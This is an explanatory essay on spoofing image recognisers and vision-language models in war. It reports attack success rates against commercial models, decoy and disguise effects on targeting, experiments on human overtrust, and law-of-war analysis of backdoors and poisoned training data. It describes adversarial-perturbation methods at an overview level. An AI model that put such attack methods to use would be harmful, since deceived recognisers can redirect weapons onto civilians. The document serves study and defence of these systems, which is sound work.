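An attacker who can edit the image file can mislead a model by altering pixels, without adding visible words. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such alterations transfer to commercial models whose internals are secret. Its method took a source picture and an unrelated target picture, then altered the source until several open image networks produced similar numbers for both. It matched the pictures both as a whole and by groups of small regions. It also varied brightness and colour balance during the calculation, so that the alteration would depend less on the quirks of any one network. No pixel could change by more than 16 of 255 brightness steps.

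The researchers asked each commercial model to describe the altered picture in no more than 25 words. GPT-4o then compared that description with the commercial model's description of the target picture, and a similarity score of at least 0.5 counted as success. The attack succeeded on an average of 75.0% of 1,000 picture pairs against six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In August 2026, the researchers tested five newer models on the same pairs, and the average success rate was 66.7%.

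The two groups contain different mixtures of models, so comparing successive models from the same company is more informative:

| Developer | Earlier model | Attack success | Newer model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |

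The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models were somewhat more resistant, and the newer Google model was slightly less resistant. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also found OpenAI's GPT-5 series more robust than GPT-4.1 on a task that required judging whether a picture and a text matched. These improvements don't amount to reliable protection, and the choice of attack mattered much more than the choice of model. AnyAttack, an older method, succeeded only 0.6% of the time against the six earlier models, so a developer who tested only with it would have thought them almost immune.

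Size also does not predict resistance well among small open models. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks succeeded about 2% of the time against Phi-3.5-Vision but more than 45% of the time against Granite-Vision-3.2-2B when the perturbation budget was large.

Jia and colleagues also passed altered pictures through six filters. On a smaller set of 100 pairs, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time without a filter. JPEG compression lowered the success rate only to 80.3%, while the best filter, a learned one called DISCO, lowered it to 58.7%.

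Asking the same model a second question may not help much either. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) altered single images to mislead Florence-2, an open model, in four tasks, including finding an object and describing the scene. The attack used full access to the model, but the commercial model GPT-4V also identified the cats in some of the altered pictures as dogs.

### What applies to military systems

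These experiments used civilian robots, simulators, public pictures and general-purpose models. None tested a military drone or image-analysis system, and they are not evidence that any army uses a vision-language model to choose targets. The Hornet was reportedly trained on video of Russian equipment, which is consistent with its using an ordinary object detector. If its software cannot read, a written instruction on a truck would affect it only as any other unfamiliar marking would.

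CloudTrack is the closest civilian equivalent to a military search, because it searches from the air for a vehicle that someone has described. If an army used a similar system to find a command vehicle, misleading words on a civilian lorry might lead it to flag the lorry. The words would have to be legible from the drone, though, and Ling and colleagues' attack already worked less well at three metres than at one. The Hornet reportedly flies at a height of 200 metres. At that distance, a sign would have to be 20 metres wide to fill as many pixels as a 30-centimetre sign does at three metres with the same camera. The sign could be smaller if the drone had a longer lens or came closer.

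Jia and colleagues altered only image files, so their results are less relevant to painted trucks than to an analyst who uses a commercial model to sort pictures from social media. An opponent could post a photograph of rocket launchers, altered so that the model describes them as farm machinery though a person would still clearly recognize them, and the analyst might never open it.

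## What a deceived recogniser does to a strike decision

When a model mistakes rocket launchers for farm machinery, the immediate result is a wrong label, and the harm depends on who or what acts on that label. An army that misses a launcher may come under fire from it. If the model instead labels something else as a launcher, an army that attacks it may waste a weapon or kill whoever is there.

### Jets that the analyst never sees

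Hinton (2023), in *Adversarial AI*, published by the Alan Turing Institute, imagines such an error in an underground command centre. Drones and satellites supply millions of frames, so recognition software first searches them for armoured vehicles, aircraft and command posts. An analyst reviews what the software flags and passes likely targets to specialists, who decide what to do. An enemy fighter squadron is parked at a rural airfield with coloured patches on its jets. The software does not flag the jets, so the analyst never sees them and they go on attacking friendly troops.

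The analyst in this story has done the job properly, since the jets produced no alert to check.

Hinton, a British artillery officer, doubts that the trick would be easy, because researchers had tested such patches by pasting them onto still pictures, not on real aircraft. Hiding a squadron is also harder than hiding one jet, because a single flagged jet would draw the analyst's attention to the whole airfield. If a patch hid each of 12 jets 90% of the time, independently, all 12 would stay hidden only 28% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, since the jets would share a pattern and a viewing angle.

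### Right a quarter of the time

A recogniser can also fail badly without an opponent. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a test of an experimental targeting program, which Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in 2021. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. It was accurate about 25% of the time, but Simpson said it was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

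Nobody had attacked the program. Simpson blamed the training data, but the test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at once, so it does not show which change caused the errors. The article does not give the number of images or explain how the Air Force measured confidence. If the scores averaged 0.9, raising the detection threshold to 0.8 would probably have removed few of the errors, and an operator reading the scores would have had no warning.

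Figures for a system in service are less extreme. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 on Maven, the main American system for finding targets in imagery and other intelligence. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. He gave no test results, but his estimate suggests how many targets a detector may miss in the field because of ordinary concealment.

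### Eighteen true alerts and twenty false ones

An operator cannot judge how far to trust an alert from an accuracy figure alone. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are real targets. It finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. That produces 18 true alerts and 0.02 × 980 = 19.6 false ones, so 48% of the alerts are right. Most alerts are false, even though the detector rarely flags a harmless object, because there are 49 harmless objects for every target.

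If the enemy adds 30 decoys and the detector accepts 80% of them, it produces 24 more false alerts, and the share of correct alerts falls to 29%. If the enemy instead disguises its 20 real vehicles and halves the detection rate, the detector finds only 9 of them.

| Situation | Real targets flagged | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 18 of 20 | 19.6 | 48% |
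| 30 decoys | 18 of 20 | 43.6 | 29% |
| Disguised targets | 9 of 20 | 19.6 | 31% |
| Decoys and disguises | 9 of 20 | 43.6 | 17% |

An analyst who checks the alerts can help a great deal. Suppose the analyst approves 95% of the real targets, 10% of the ordinary false alerts and half of the decoys, which are built to fool people too. Without deception, about 19 strikes follow, and 90% of them hit real targets. With decoys and disguises, about 22 strikes follow. Only 38% of these hit real targets, and 12 hit decoys. The analyst can do nothing about the 11 targets that the detector missed.

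In this example, the number of harmless objects attacked stays at about two under deception, but it might rise if commanders respond by lowering the detection threshold to recover the disguised vehicles. If that raises the false alarm rate from 2% to 6%, the analyst receives about 59 ordinary false alerts and approves six of them, which could be farm lorries whose owners had no part in the deception.

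### Where the weapon goes

The mildest result of a false positive is a wasted weapon. Russian operators, for example, used at least two drones on the replica F-16 at Kanatove. The attacker loses more if the weapon is scarce or the launch reveals where it came from.

Friendly fire is possible if two armies drive the same model of truck and tell their vehicles apart by paint, markings and position. A detector retrained to ignore paint, to counter zebra stripes, loses one of those clues.

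Civilians can die even when the recogniser labels an object correctly. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) investigates a strike during the 2019 American raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria. According to Bureau of AI's summary, *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle carrying a farm labourer and two friends, and a ground commander then called in an attack. The friends died and the labourer lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

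The software correctly detected a vehicle. The fatal error was concluding that the people in it were a threat. Nobody has suggested that the labourer deceived the software, and the summary does not show how much the detection influenced the commander. But a deceived detector would enter the decision at the same point, where a box on a screen gives someone a reason to look at a vehicle as a possible target.

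The missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is evidence about databases and checking, not about machine vision. It killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence that did not show the school, and former military officials blamed people rather than AI, as Livingstone reports. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a note that identified the school but that the military missed.

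False alerts can also make people stop using a system. In DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help, according to TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. An enemy might use decoys to provoke the same reaction. When seven alerts in ten are wrong, it becomes reasonable to ignore them, but an operator who does so misses the real targets the software found.

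Distrusting a correct identification can also kill people. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### What the person checking can see

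Human confirmation works best when the person has evidence that did not come from the deceived model, such as the original image. An officer who receives only coordinates and the word "launcher" has nothing to check the label against.

A deceived system can also wrongly report that an area is clear of civilians. In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote a United Nations study of data problems in autonomous systems, gives the example of a deceived reconnaissance drone that reports civilians are very unlikely to be in an area. Soldiers relying on the report might not know it was wrong or have time to check it. An operator could examine the target carefully and still approve a strike that kills the people around it.

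There is often little time to check a target. The White House said that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. Staff may have had longer than four minutes to check each target, because many teams work at once and some targets may have been prepared long before. At the same rate, 50 teams working around the clock would each have three and a half hours per target. The time available for each check therefore depends as much on the number of qualified people as on the speed of the software.

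The evidence on how long operators spend reviewing proposed targets is uncertain. For example, War on the Rocks (2026) repeats reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that proposes people as targets, spent little time on each proposal, but it calls these reports politically contested. Kahn and colleagues think early accounts of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong.

### Experiments on following advice

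Experiments have found that people sometimes rely too much on a machine's advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They have also found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people relied strongly on useless advice. Participants in a simulated drone campaign saw a series of eight pictures, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

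In the first experiment, with 135 people, when the robot disagreed with participants, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, it would have fallen to about 46%, so they kept some ability to tell when their first answer was right. The people who changed their minds had also been less confident to begin with.

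The task tested memory of a symbol that had vanished, so participants could not look again for evidence. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend it to model military target identification. The task is closer to the situation of an officer who must decide after a brief glimpse than to that of an analyst with the image on screen.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, classify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wingtips and tail. The cadets had 10 seconds in easier rounds and 7 in harder ones. They then received advice presented as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

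Kahn and colleagues' main result is that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These appear to be percentages of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

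The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and treats this as algorithm aversion. Judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include cases where people kept an answer that already agreed with the advice. If so, it greatly overstates how often they rejected advice that would have corrected them.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. Giving more weight to a well-tested system is sensible in ordinary use, but a system can keep its good reputation after an enemy has found a way to fool it. The experiment also could not measure what people do when a system fails to alert them, as in Hinton's story.

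*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was greatest when many civilians might be harmed, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias.

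Participants could be more reluctant without being better at detecting errors. The published summaries do not report whether they could distinguish good recommendations from bad ones, and more detail might not help against a decoy. The system would have plenty of accurate details to display about a convincing plywood launcher, including its length, outline and position beside a road.

Holbrook's result may differ from the military ones partly because the participants and tasks were different. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies of automation bias in other fields and found much weaker evidence of it, or none, where experts did work that resembled their real jobs. Trained analysts with time and an image to inspect will probably catch many errors, but it would be unsafe to assume the same of a tired officer who approves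 labels at night.

Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that a human override just before an attack is the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's error, because time is short and the decision is often irreversible. That is a good reason to add earlier checks, but a weaker reason to remove the last one, which stopped nine of every ten ordinary false alerts in the worked example.

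### After the link is gone

The last human check on a homing drone may come well before impact, especially if jamming cuts the radio link. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes Ukrainian tests in September 2026 that required drones to lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without further steering.

At 100 km/h, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If its video is 1,280 pixels wide and shows a 60-degree field of view, a seven-metre truck seen from the side spans about 16 pixels at 500 metres and 155 at 50 metres. The sagging canvas or missing wheels that would expose a decoy may become visible only after the operator has lost the video feed. A red cross on the truck or a group of children beside it may also become visible too late.

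The operator has still chosen a particular object, which limits what can go wrong. In the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, no operator had chosen one. Russian operators launched about six drones with no radio link towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. One drone's software selected the target, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise, according to a New York Times investigation that Hindustan Times summarises. The drone missed and hit the wall of an apartment building, and three people died.

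There is no sign that anyone deceived this drone, and its recognition may have been correct. But it had no link, so no one could have called it off. Investigators also found unencrypted computers in two of the drones and could read the code that specified what to attack. A defender with that information would know which objects to cover and which to imitate.

### The argument against autonomous weapons

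Some critics argue that the possibility of deception is a reason to reject autonomous weapons altogether. They begin from the premise that software selects the target, so whoever deceives the recogniser also redirects the weapon. This premise is hard to dispute, since under the Red Cross's definition, as reported by Hindustan Times, the weapon's user does not choose or even know the specific target.

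The next premise is that developers cannot know in advance what will fool a trained model. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, says that a model's decision rules emerge from training and that its performance degrades without warning on unfamiliar inputs. The Air Force test is a good example. Evidence that computed patterns work outdoors is much weaker, but disguises and decoys do not depend on such patterns.

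The argument also depends on opponents searching for these weaknesses. Armies have always tried to deceive each other, and the painted trucks and roadside dummies in Ukraine suggest that some are already trying to deceive machine vision, although nobody has shown that either the trucks or the dummies succeeded.

The argument also assumes that nobody will notice the deception in time. ARI claims that human supervision fails under realistic conditions when the supervisor can only intervene, partly because of automation bias. The experiments on military personnel make automation bias a less certain explanation than ARI suggests. Lack of time and lost radio links are stronger grounds for the claim, and a supervisor cannot intervene without a link, regardless of automation bias.

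Finally, deception has to cause morally significant harm, and this is the weakest step. An army that hides its tanks or puts out decoys usually wants the enemy to miss or waste weapons. An enemy that loses a drone to a plywood decoy has suffered a military setback but has not committed a wrong. Deception endangers civilians less directly, when a decoy stands near houses or when developers respond to disguises by making the weapon less selective. For example, if tank crews copy the heat pattern of a bus, the enemy may begin to treat buses as possible tanks.

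### People, places and ships

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that people are deceived too. The crew of the Vincennes mistook an airliner for a threat without any enemy deception, and a ban on autonomous weapons would leave such decisions to people like them. The comparison should therefore be between the harm that people and autonomous weapons would do in the same conditions, but no published test has measured this under deliberate deception.

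Human observers' errors vary more than those of drones running the same software. If each of ten observers has a 30% chance of accepting a decoy, and their errors are unrelated, all ten will accept it about six times in a million. Ten drones with identical software, a similar view and the same error rate may all accept it together 30% of the time. Real observers share some errors, especially if they talk to each other, so the difference would be smaller in practice. An enemy who finds a flaw in one copy of a model can still exploit it in every copy until the developers fix it.

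Another reply is that commanders can limit errors by restricting where a weapon may attack and what types of target it may engage. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes operators who define a set of targets and a "kill box", the area in which a weapon may attack them. In the worked example, a 2% false alarm rate produced about 20 false alerts among 980 harmless objects. If these limits left only ten harmless objects, the same rate would produce 0.2 false alerts on average.

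Drawing a box around the target works only if the commander knows what is in the box and the weapon stays inside it. A road that is empty at dawn may be full of cars by eight, and the drone at Zaporizhzhia killed people beside a building that was apparently not its target. The enemy may also park a decoy launcher next to houses, so a box drawn around the reported launcher can include them.

Some targets are hard to confuse with civilians. A warship at sea is much more distinctive than a pickup truck, and a weapon that attacks only uncrewed drones in flight would rarely hurt anyone through mistaken recognition alone. Holland Michel, speaking to Popular Science, warned that incomplete data could still lead a weapon meant only for machines to attack people. That risk depends on what else is within the weapon's reach. Far out at sea there may be nobody for miles, but a weapon that attacks trucks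 on a supply road has to distinguish army drivers from farmers, and army drivers have a strong incentive to make that difficult.

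## The law of war when spoofing redirects an attack

When a truck crew fools an image recogniser, the enemy's weapon may hit somebody else. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, places its strictest duties towards civilians on the side that attacks. It is usually obvious which side that is, but if one army fires a weapon and the other has tampered with what the weapon recognises, each can call the other the attacker, and both may fail to take the required care.

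In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical massacre. An army called Alpha occupies a town and guards it with AI-controlled sentry guns. To make the guns fire on townspeople, its enemy, Beta, has turtle figurines handed out at the market. The figurines have a pattern like the one on the printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. The guns kill dozens of people carrying them, and public outrage forces Alpha to withdraw all of its guns.

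### What each side owes to civilians

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but its basic rules on attacks also bind them as customary law. An attacker has three main duties:

- Distinction (Article 48) means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A tank is a lawful target and a bus full of commuters is not.
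- Proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
- Precautions (Article 57) include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

A side that is not attacking has lighter duties. It must respect distinction, take constant care to spare civilians (Article 57(1)) and protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations (Article 58), but it does not have to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. If Beta's turtles count only as a defensive measure, the proportionality rule does not apply to its use of them.

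Article 49(1) defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". A turtle or a sticker is not violent in itself. Neither is the code in a cyberattack, but lawyers increasingly treat a cyber operation as an attack if it foreseeably causes death, injury or damage. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, applies the same reasoning to measures designed to deceive AI. Kwik covers computed patterns, poisoned training data and backdoors, in which an attacker poisons a model so that it errs whenever a chosen trigger appears.

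### Five aims

Kwik's method is to identify Beta's aim, and then the harm Beta intends or can reasonably foresee. If that harm is violent, the countermeasure is an attack and Beta takes on an attacker's duties.

| Kwik's category | What Beta wants | Is it an attack by Beta? |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | Alpha's weapon hits Alpha's own forces | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | Alpha's weapon hits civilians | Yes |
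| Agnostic false positive | Alpha's weapon hits anything except Beta's forces | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| False negative | Alpha's weapon misses Beta's forces | Usually not |
| Random drop | Alpha's system makes more errors of any kind | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |

If Beta intends violence, the countermeasure is an attack even if it fails, just as a missile is still an attack if air defences shoot it down. Handing out the turtles would therefore be unlawful even if the sentry guns ignored them. This rule matters because computed patterns often fail.

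In the other cases, much depends on how well Beta can foresee the harm. If Beta poisons a model that Alpha will not use for another month, it can hardly calculate the harm to civilians in places Alpha has not yet chosen. Kwik doubts that this would be an attack, though it might breach the duty of constant care. A backdoor is the most likely to qualify as an attack, because Beta chooses when and where to show the trigger.

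### A tank that the detector misses

If Beta paints a tank with a pattern that makes Alpha's detector miss it, this is a ruse, a lawful deception. Article 37(2) lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples of ruses, so the mannequins beside Russian supply roads are also lawful.

Some lawyers define hostile acts more broadly, to include anything that seriously damages the enemy's military capacity. On that view, a pattern that blinded a whole fleet of drones might be an attack. Kwik thinks the difference would matter little in practice, since hiding a tank adds hardly any risk to civilians and Beta could easily meet an attacker's duties.

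That holds only if the drone breaks off its attack when it finds no tank. If Beta knows that the drone will instead attack the next vehicle on the road, and that the road is full of commuters, hiding the tank also redirects the weapon. Beta would then have to consider what else the drone might hit.

### A bus that the detector labels a tank

Suppose Beta puts a pattern on a civilian bus so that Alpha's drone labels it a tank. If Beta does this to get the passengers killed, it is attacking civilians, which Article 51(2) forbids, and those responsible may be guilty of a war crime under Article 85(3)(a).

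Even if Beta only wants Alpha to waste a drone, Kwik would call this an attack if Beta can foresee that the drone will hit the bus. The result would probably be the same under the Oslo Manual, a nonbinding 2020 statement of the law by a group of experts. The manual makes an intruder responsible for knowingly causing a weapon to strike a target of his choice, and Beta chose the bus by marking it.

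The experts disagree about cases where Beta does not choose what the weapon hits. Suppose Beta lights a street so that Alpha's detector labels every vehicle a tank. There are 20 vehicles, five of them with people inside, and eight drones each hit a different vehicle at random. On average they hit two occupied vehicles, and they have about a 95% chance of hitting at least one. Beta cannot predict which vehicles the drones will hit, but it can be almost certain that people will die.

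Kwik would treat Beta as the attacker here because foreseeable harm is enough. Under the Oslo Manual, Beta becomes responsible if it intends the strikes to be indiscriminate. If Beta only foresees indiscriminate strikes, it may breach Articles 57(1) and 58(c), but the manual suggests that Alpha keeps the attacker's duties.

William Boothby, a retired legal officer of the Royal Air Force, is also reluctant to treat Beta as the attacker. He has called it a "parry" when a defender redirects a weapon away from its target without using it as his own. In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), he accepts that there is a strong argument for calling a side the attacker if it takes complete control of a missile and uses it to cause harm. But if it deflects the missile without directing it at anything else, he thinks the violence probably remains the act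 of whoever fired it. He calls these thoughts preliminary and says many cases in between will be hard to classify.

Kwik goes further mainly because even a careful army often cannot detect the deception before its weapon fires. If Alpha cannot protect the civilians and Beta has no duty to, nobody will. This argument is strongest for backdoors and poisoned data, which Alpha may have no practical way to find. It is weaker for painted patterns because those that work outdoors tend to be conspicuous, though Alpha may still not realise what they are for.

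The argument also seems to apply to deceiving people, not just machines. Kwik mentions false intelligence reports that Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. German officers could not recognise the deception either. If foreseeable harm made such a deception an attack, Britain would have been attacking its own citizens, which does not fit easily with "violence against the adversary". Boothby's view avoids this problem but leaves Beta with only the lighter duties. Even those forbid Beta from using a pattern that will obviously make Alpha's weapon fire into a crowded street.

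### A tank that the detector labels an ambulance

Making a tank look like an ambulance raises a separate question of perfidy, because the law obliges armies to spare ambulances. Article 37(1) forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. A soldier commits perfidy if he leads the enemy to believe that the law requires them to protect him, intending to betray that trust. Waving a white flag and then opening fire is the classic example. Camouflage is different because it hides a soldier without suggesting that he is legally protected.

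If Beta paints a large red cross on its tank, it misuses a protected emblem, whether or not machine vision is involved. The word "ambulance" in large letters would deceive both people and a vision-language model. The harder case is a computed pattern that makes the software label the tank an ambulance, while any person would still see a tank. Alpha's drone turns away and the tank goes on to kill Alpha's soldiers, although nobody on Alpha's side believed anything false.

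Kwik offers two readings of Article 37(1). Under the first, deceiving the software may count as deceiving Alpha if the software is an extension of Alpha's will. Kwik prefers the second, under which the article protects human trust, which software does not have. The case for perfidy is stronger if an operator sees the label "ambulance" and cancels the strike, because the pattern has then deceived a person.

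The wording favours Kwik's narrow reading, since "confidence" and belief are things that people have. But the ban also exists to protect real ambulances, and the narrow reading weakens that protection. An army that loses soldiers to a tank labelled "ambulance" will probably stop its drones from relying on that label, even if no person was deceived. Under the narrow reading, the same trick might also be perfidy against a drone with an operator but lawful against one without.

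Intent would be difficult to prove on either reading. Beta cannot normally see the output of Alpha's software, so the tank's crew may know only that drones do not attack it. Kwik therefore distinguishes a pattern designed to produce a protected label from one that does so by accident. Records from Beta's laboratory could show which kind Beta used, because a targeted attack requires someone to specify the wrong label, as the turtle's makers did with "rifle".

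If the tank merely escapes, nobody has been killed, injured or captured, so Article 37(1) does not apply. Kwik calls this "simple perfidy" and considers it harmful because it makes soldiers less willing to respect protected status. Perfidious use of the red cross is a war crime under Article 85(3)(f) if it causes death or serious injury. It is unclear whether a pattern that contains no visible cross uses the emblem.

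Beta might also make Alpha's software falsely detect dozens of civilians on the roof of an arms depot, so that Alpha calls off its strike as disproportionate. This resembles the use of human shields, which Article 51(7) forbids. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not shielding, because no civilian is in danger, but he accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

### What Alpha still has to check

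Beta's violations do not release Alpha from its own duties to civilians (Article 51(8)). Alpha must do everything feasible to verify its target, and a high score from a recogniser is weak verification if Alpha has reason to expect spoofing. Article 50(1) requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, but a spoofed model may give a wrong label with such a high score that the attacker sees no reason for doubt.

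Alpha's duties begin before the battle, because Article 36 requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The notes to *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* cite Boothby's argument that armies must do everything feasible to keep weapons robust against known kinds of interference that would make them indiscriminate. Commanders may generally trust their army's review of a weapon, but they must watch for signs in the field that an enemy has compromised the weapon.

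This duty covers only deception that Alpha could foresee and identify. An army that trains a model on pictures from unverified sources would find it hard to excuse a weapon whose model was poisoned, but one that secured its data properly might not be at fault for missing an expert's backdoor. The use of disguises and decoys in Ukraine has been so widely publicised that no army can now claim to be surprised by them. A detector that misses striped trucks is mainly a military problem, but it becomes a legal one if retraining makes the detector flag civilian trucks.

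Reviewers may not know to ask about such things. In *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a presentation given in Brussels in June, Kwik (2026) argues that reviews overlook factors that matter because the legal rules are abstract and the systems technically complicated. Frequent updates add to the difficulty, since reviewers who need months to assess a model that developers change every week will always be examining an old version.

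### Who answers for the strike

Suppose Alpha's drone hits the bus. Alpha may be responsible as a state if it used a weapon it had failed to check, and Beta may be responsible if it made the bus look like a tank. One side's fault does not cancel the other's. However, the Oslo Manual recognises that when both sides are fighting for control of a weapon, it may be impossible to hold either responsible.

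Convicting a person of a war crime is more difficult because the prosecution must prove their state of mind. An operator who honestly believed that the bus was a tank did not intend to kill civilians. The engineer who designed the pattern may have intended to kill civilians but may never have seen the bus. Boothby, writing for the Lieber Institute, asks whether criminal law could deal with a case in which Alpha's software chose the target and an automatic defence system diverted the weapon onto civilians.

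Kwik suggests inferring intent from the technique. A backdoor, for example, gives Beta so much control that Beta almost certainly wanted the result. He urges armies to keep good records, since the weapon's owner is probably the only party able to find out what went wrong. But the owner also has an interest in blaming the enemy for the error. Kwik concedes that evidence of intent will often be secret or missing, and says his method is mainly for armies that want to know their duties beforehand.

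If a system only advises an officer, the officer's decision comes between the deception and the strike. In his Lieber Institute post, Kwik says lawyers would then have to ask whether the officer acted reasonably in following the advice, and whether Beta could foresee that he would follow it.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE on LAWS) drafted possible rules. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, would prohibit using a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area and the duration, test weapons in realistic simulations, and review changes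 that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets.

The draft does not mention reliability or interference by an enemy. It refers to countermeasures only in a clause that lets states keep a few unlawful weapons to develop defences against them. This is surprising because the group had told states in its 2019 guiding principles to consider safeguards against hacking and "data spoofing" when developing these weapons. The duty to anticipate effects could still cover spoofing. Even when users cannot predict which patterns will fool a weapon, they can limit the harm if it can attack only within an empty stretch of desert, but not if it is used in a town.

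The experts adopted a later version by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's chair summarised it for diplomats the following week, listing human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but he did not mention enemy interference. Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been deleted, according to an automatic transcript of the preparations for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Turkey said for the record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard, according to another UN transcript.

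The review conference ended early on 21 November. States gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* says that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach.

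The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which could be read to include easily spoofed weapons. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The ban on targeting people would have kept Alpha's sentry guns out of the town, whatever the villagers were carrying. The limit to military objects would protect the bus less, because a weapon that may attack only tanks can still mistake a bus for one.

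## Training and certifying models to resist attack

An army that expects the enemy to spoof its recogniser can restrict where a weapon operates and what it may attack, and can also try to make the recogniser harder to fool. Researchers have published defences for more than a decade, and attackers have broken most of them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) lists three approaches that have held up: training a model on attacked pictures, proving that no small change will alter its answer, and combining its answers over many noisy copies of a picture. All of this work started with small changes to image files, which are very different from paint on a truck.

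### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training got its standard form from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote it as a minimax problem, in which one side minimises what the other maximises:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

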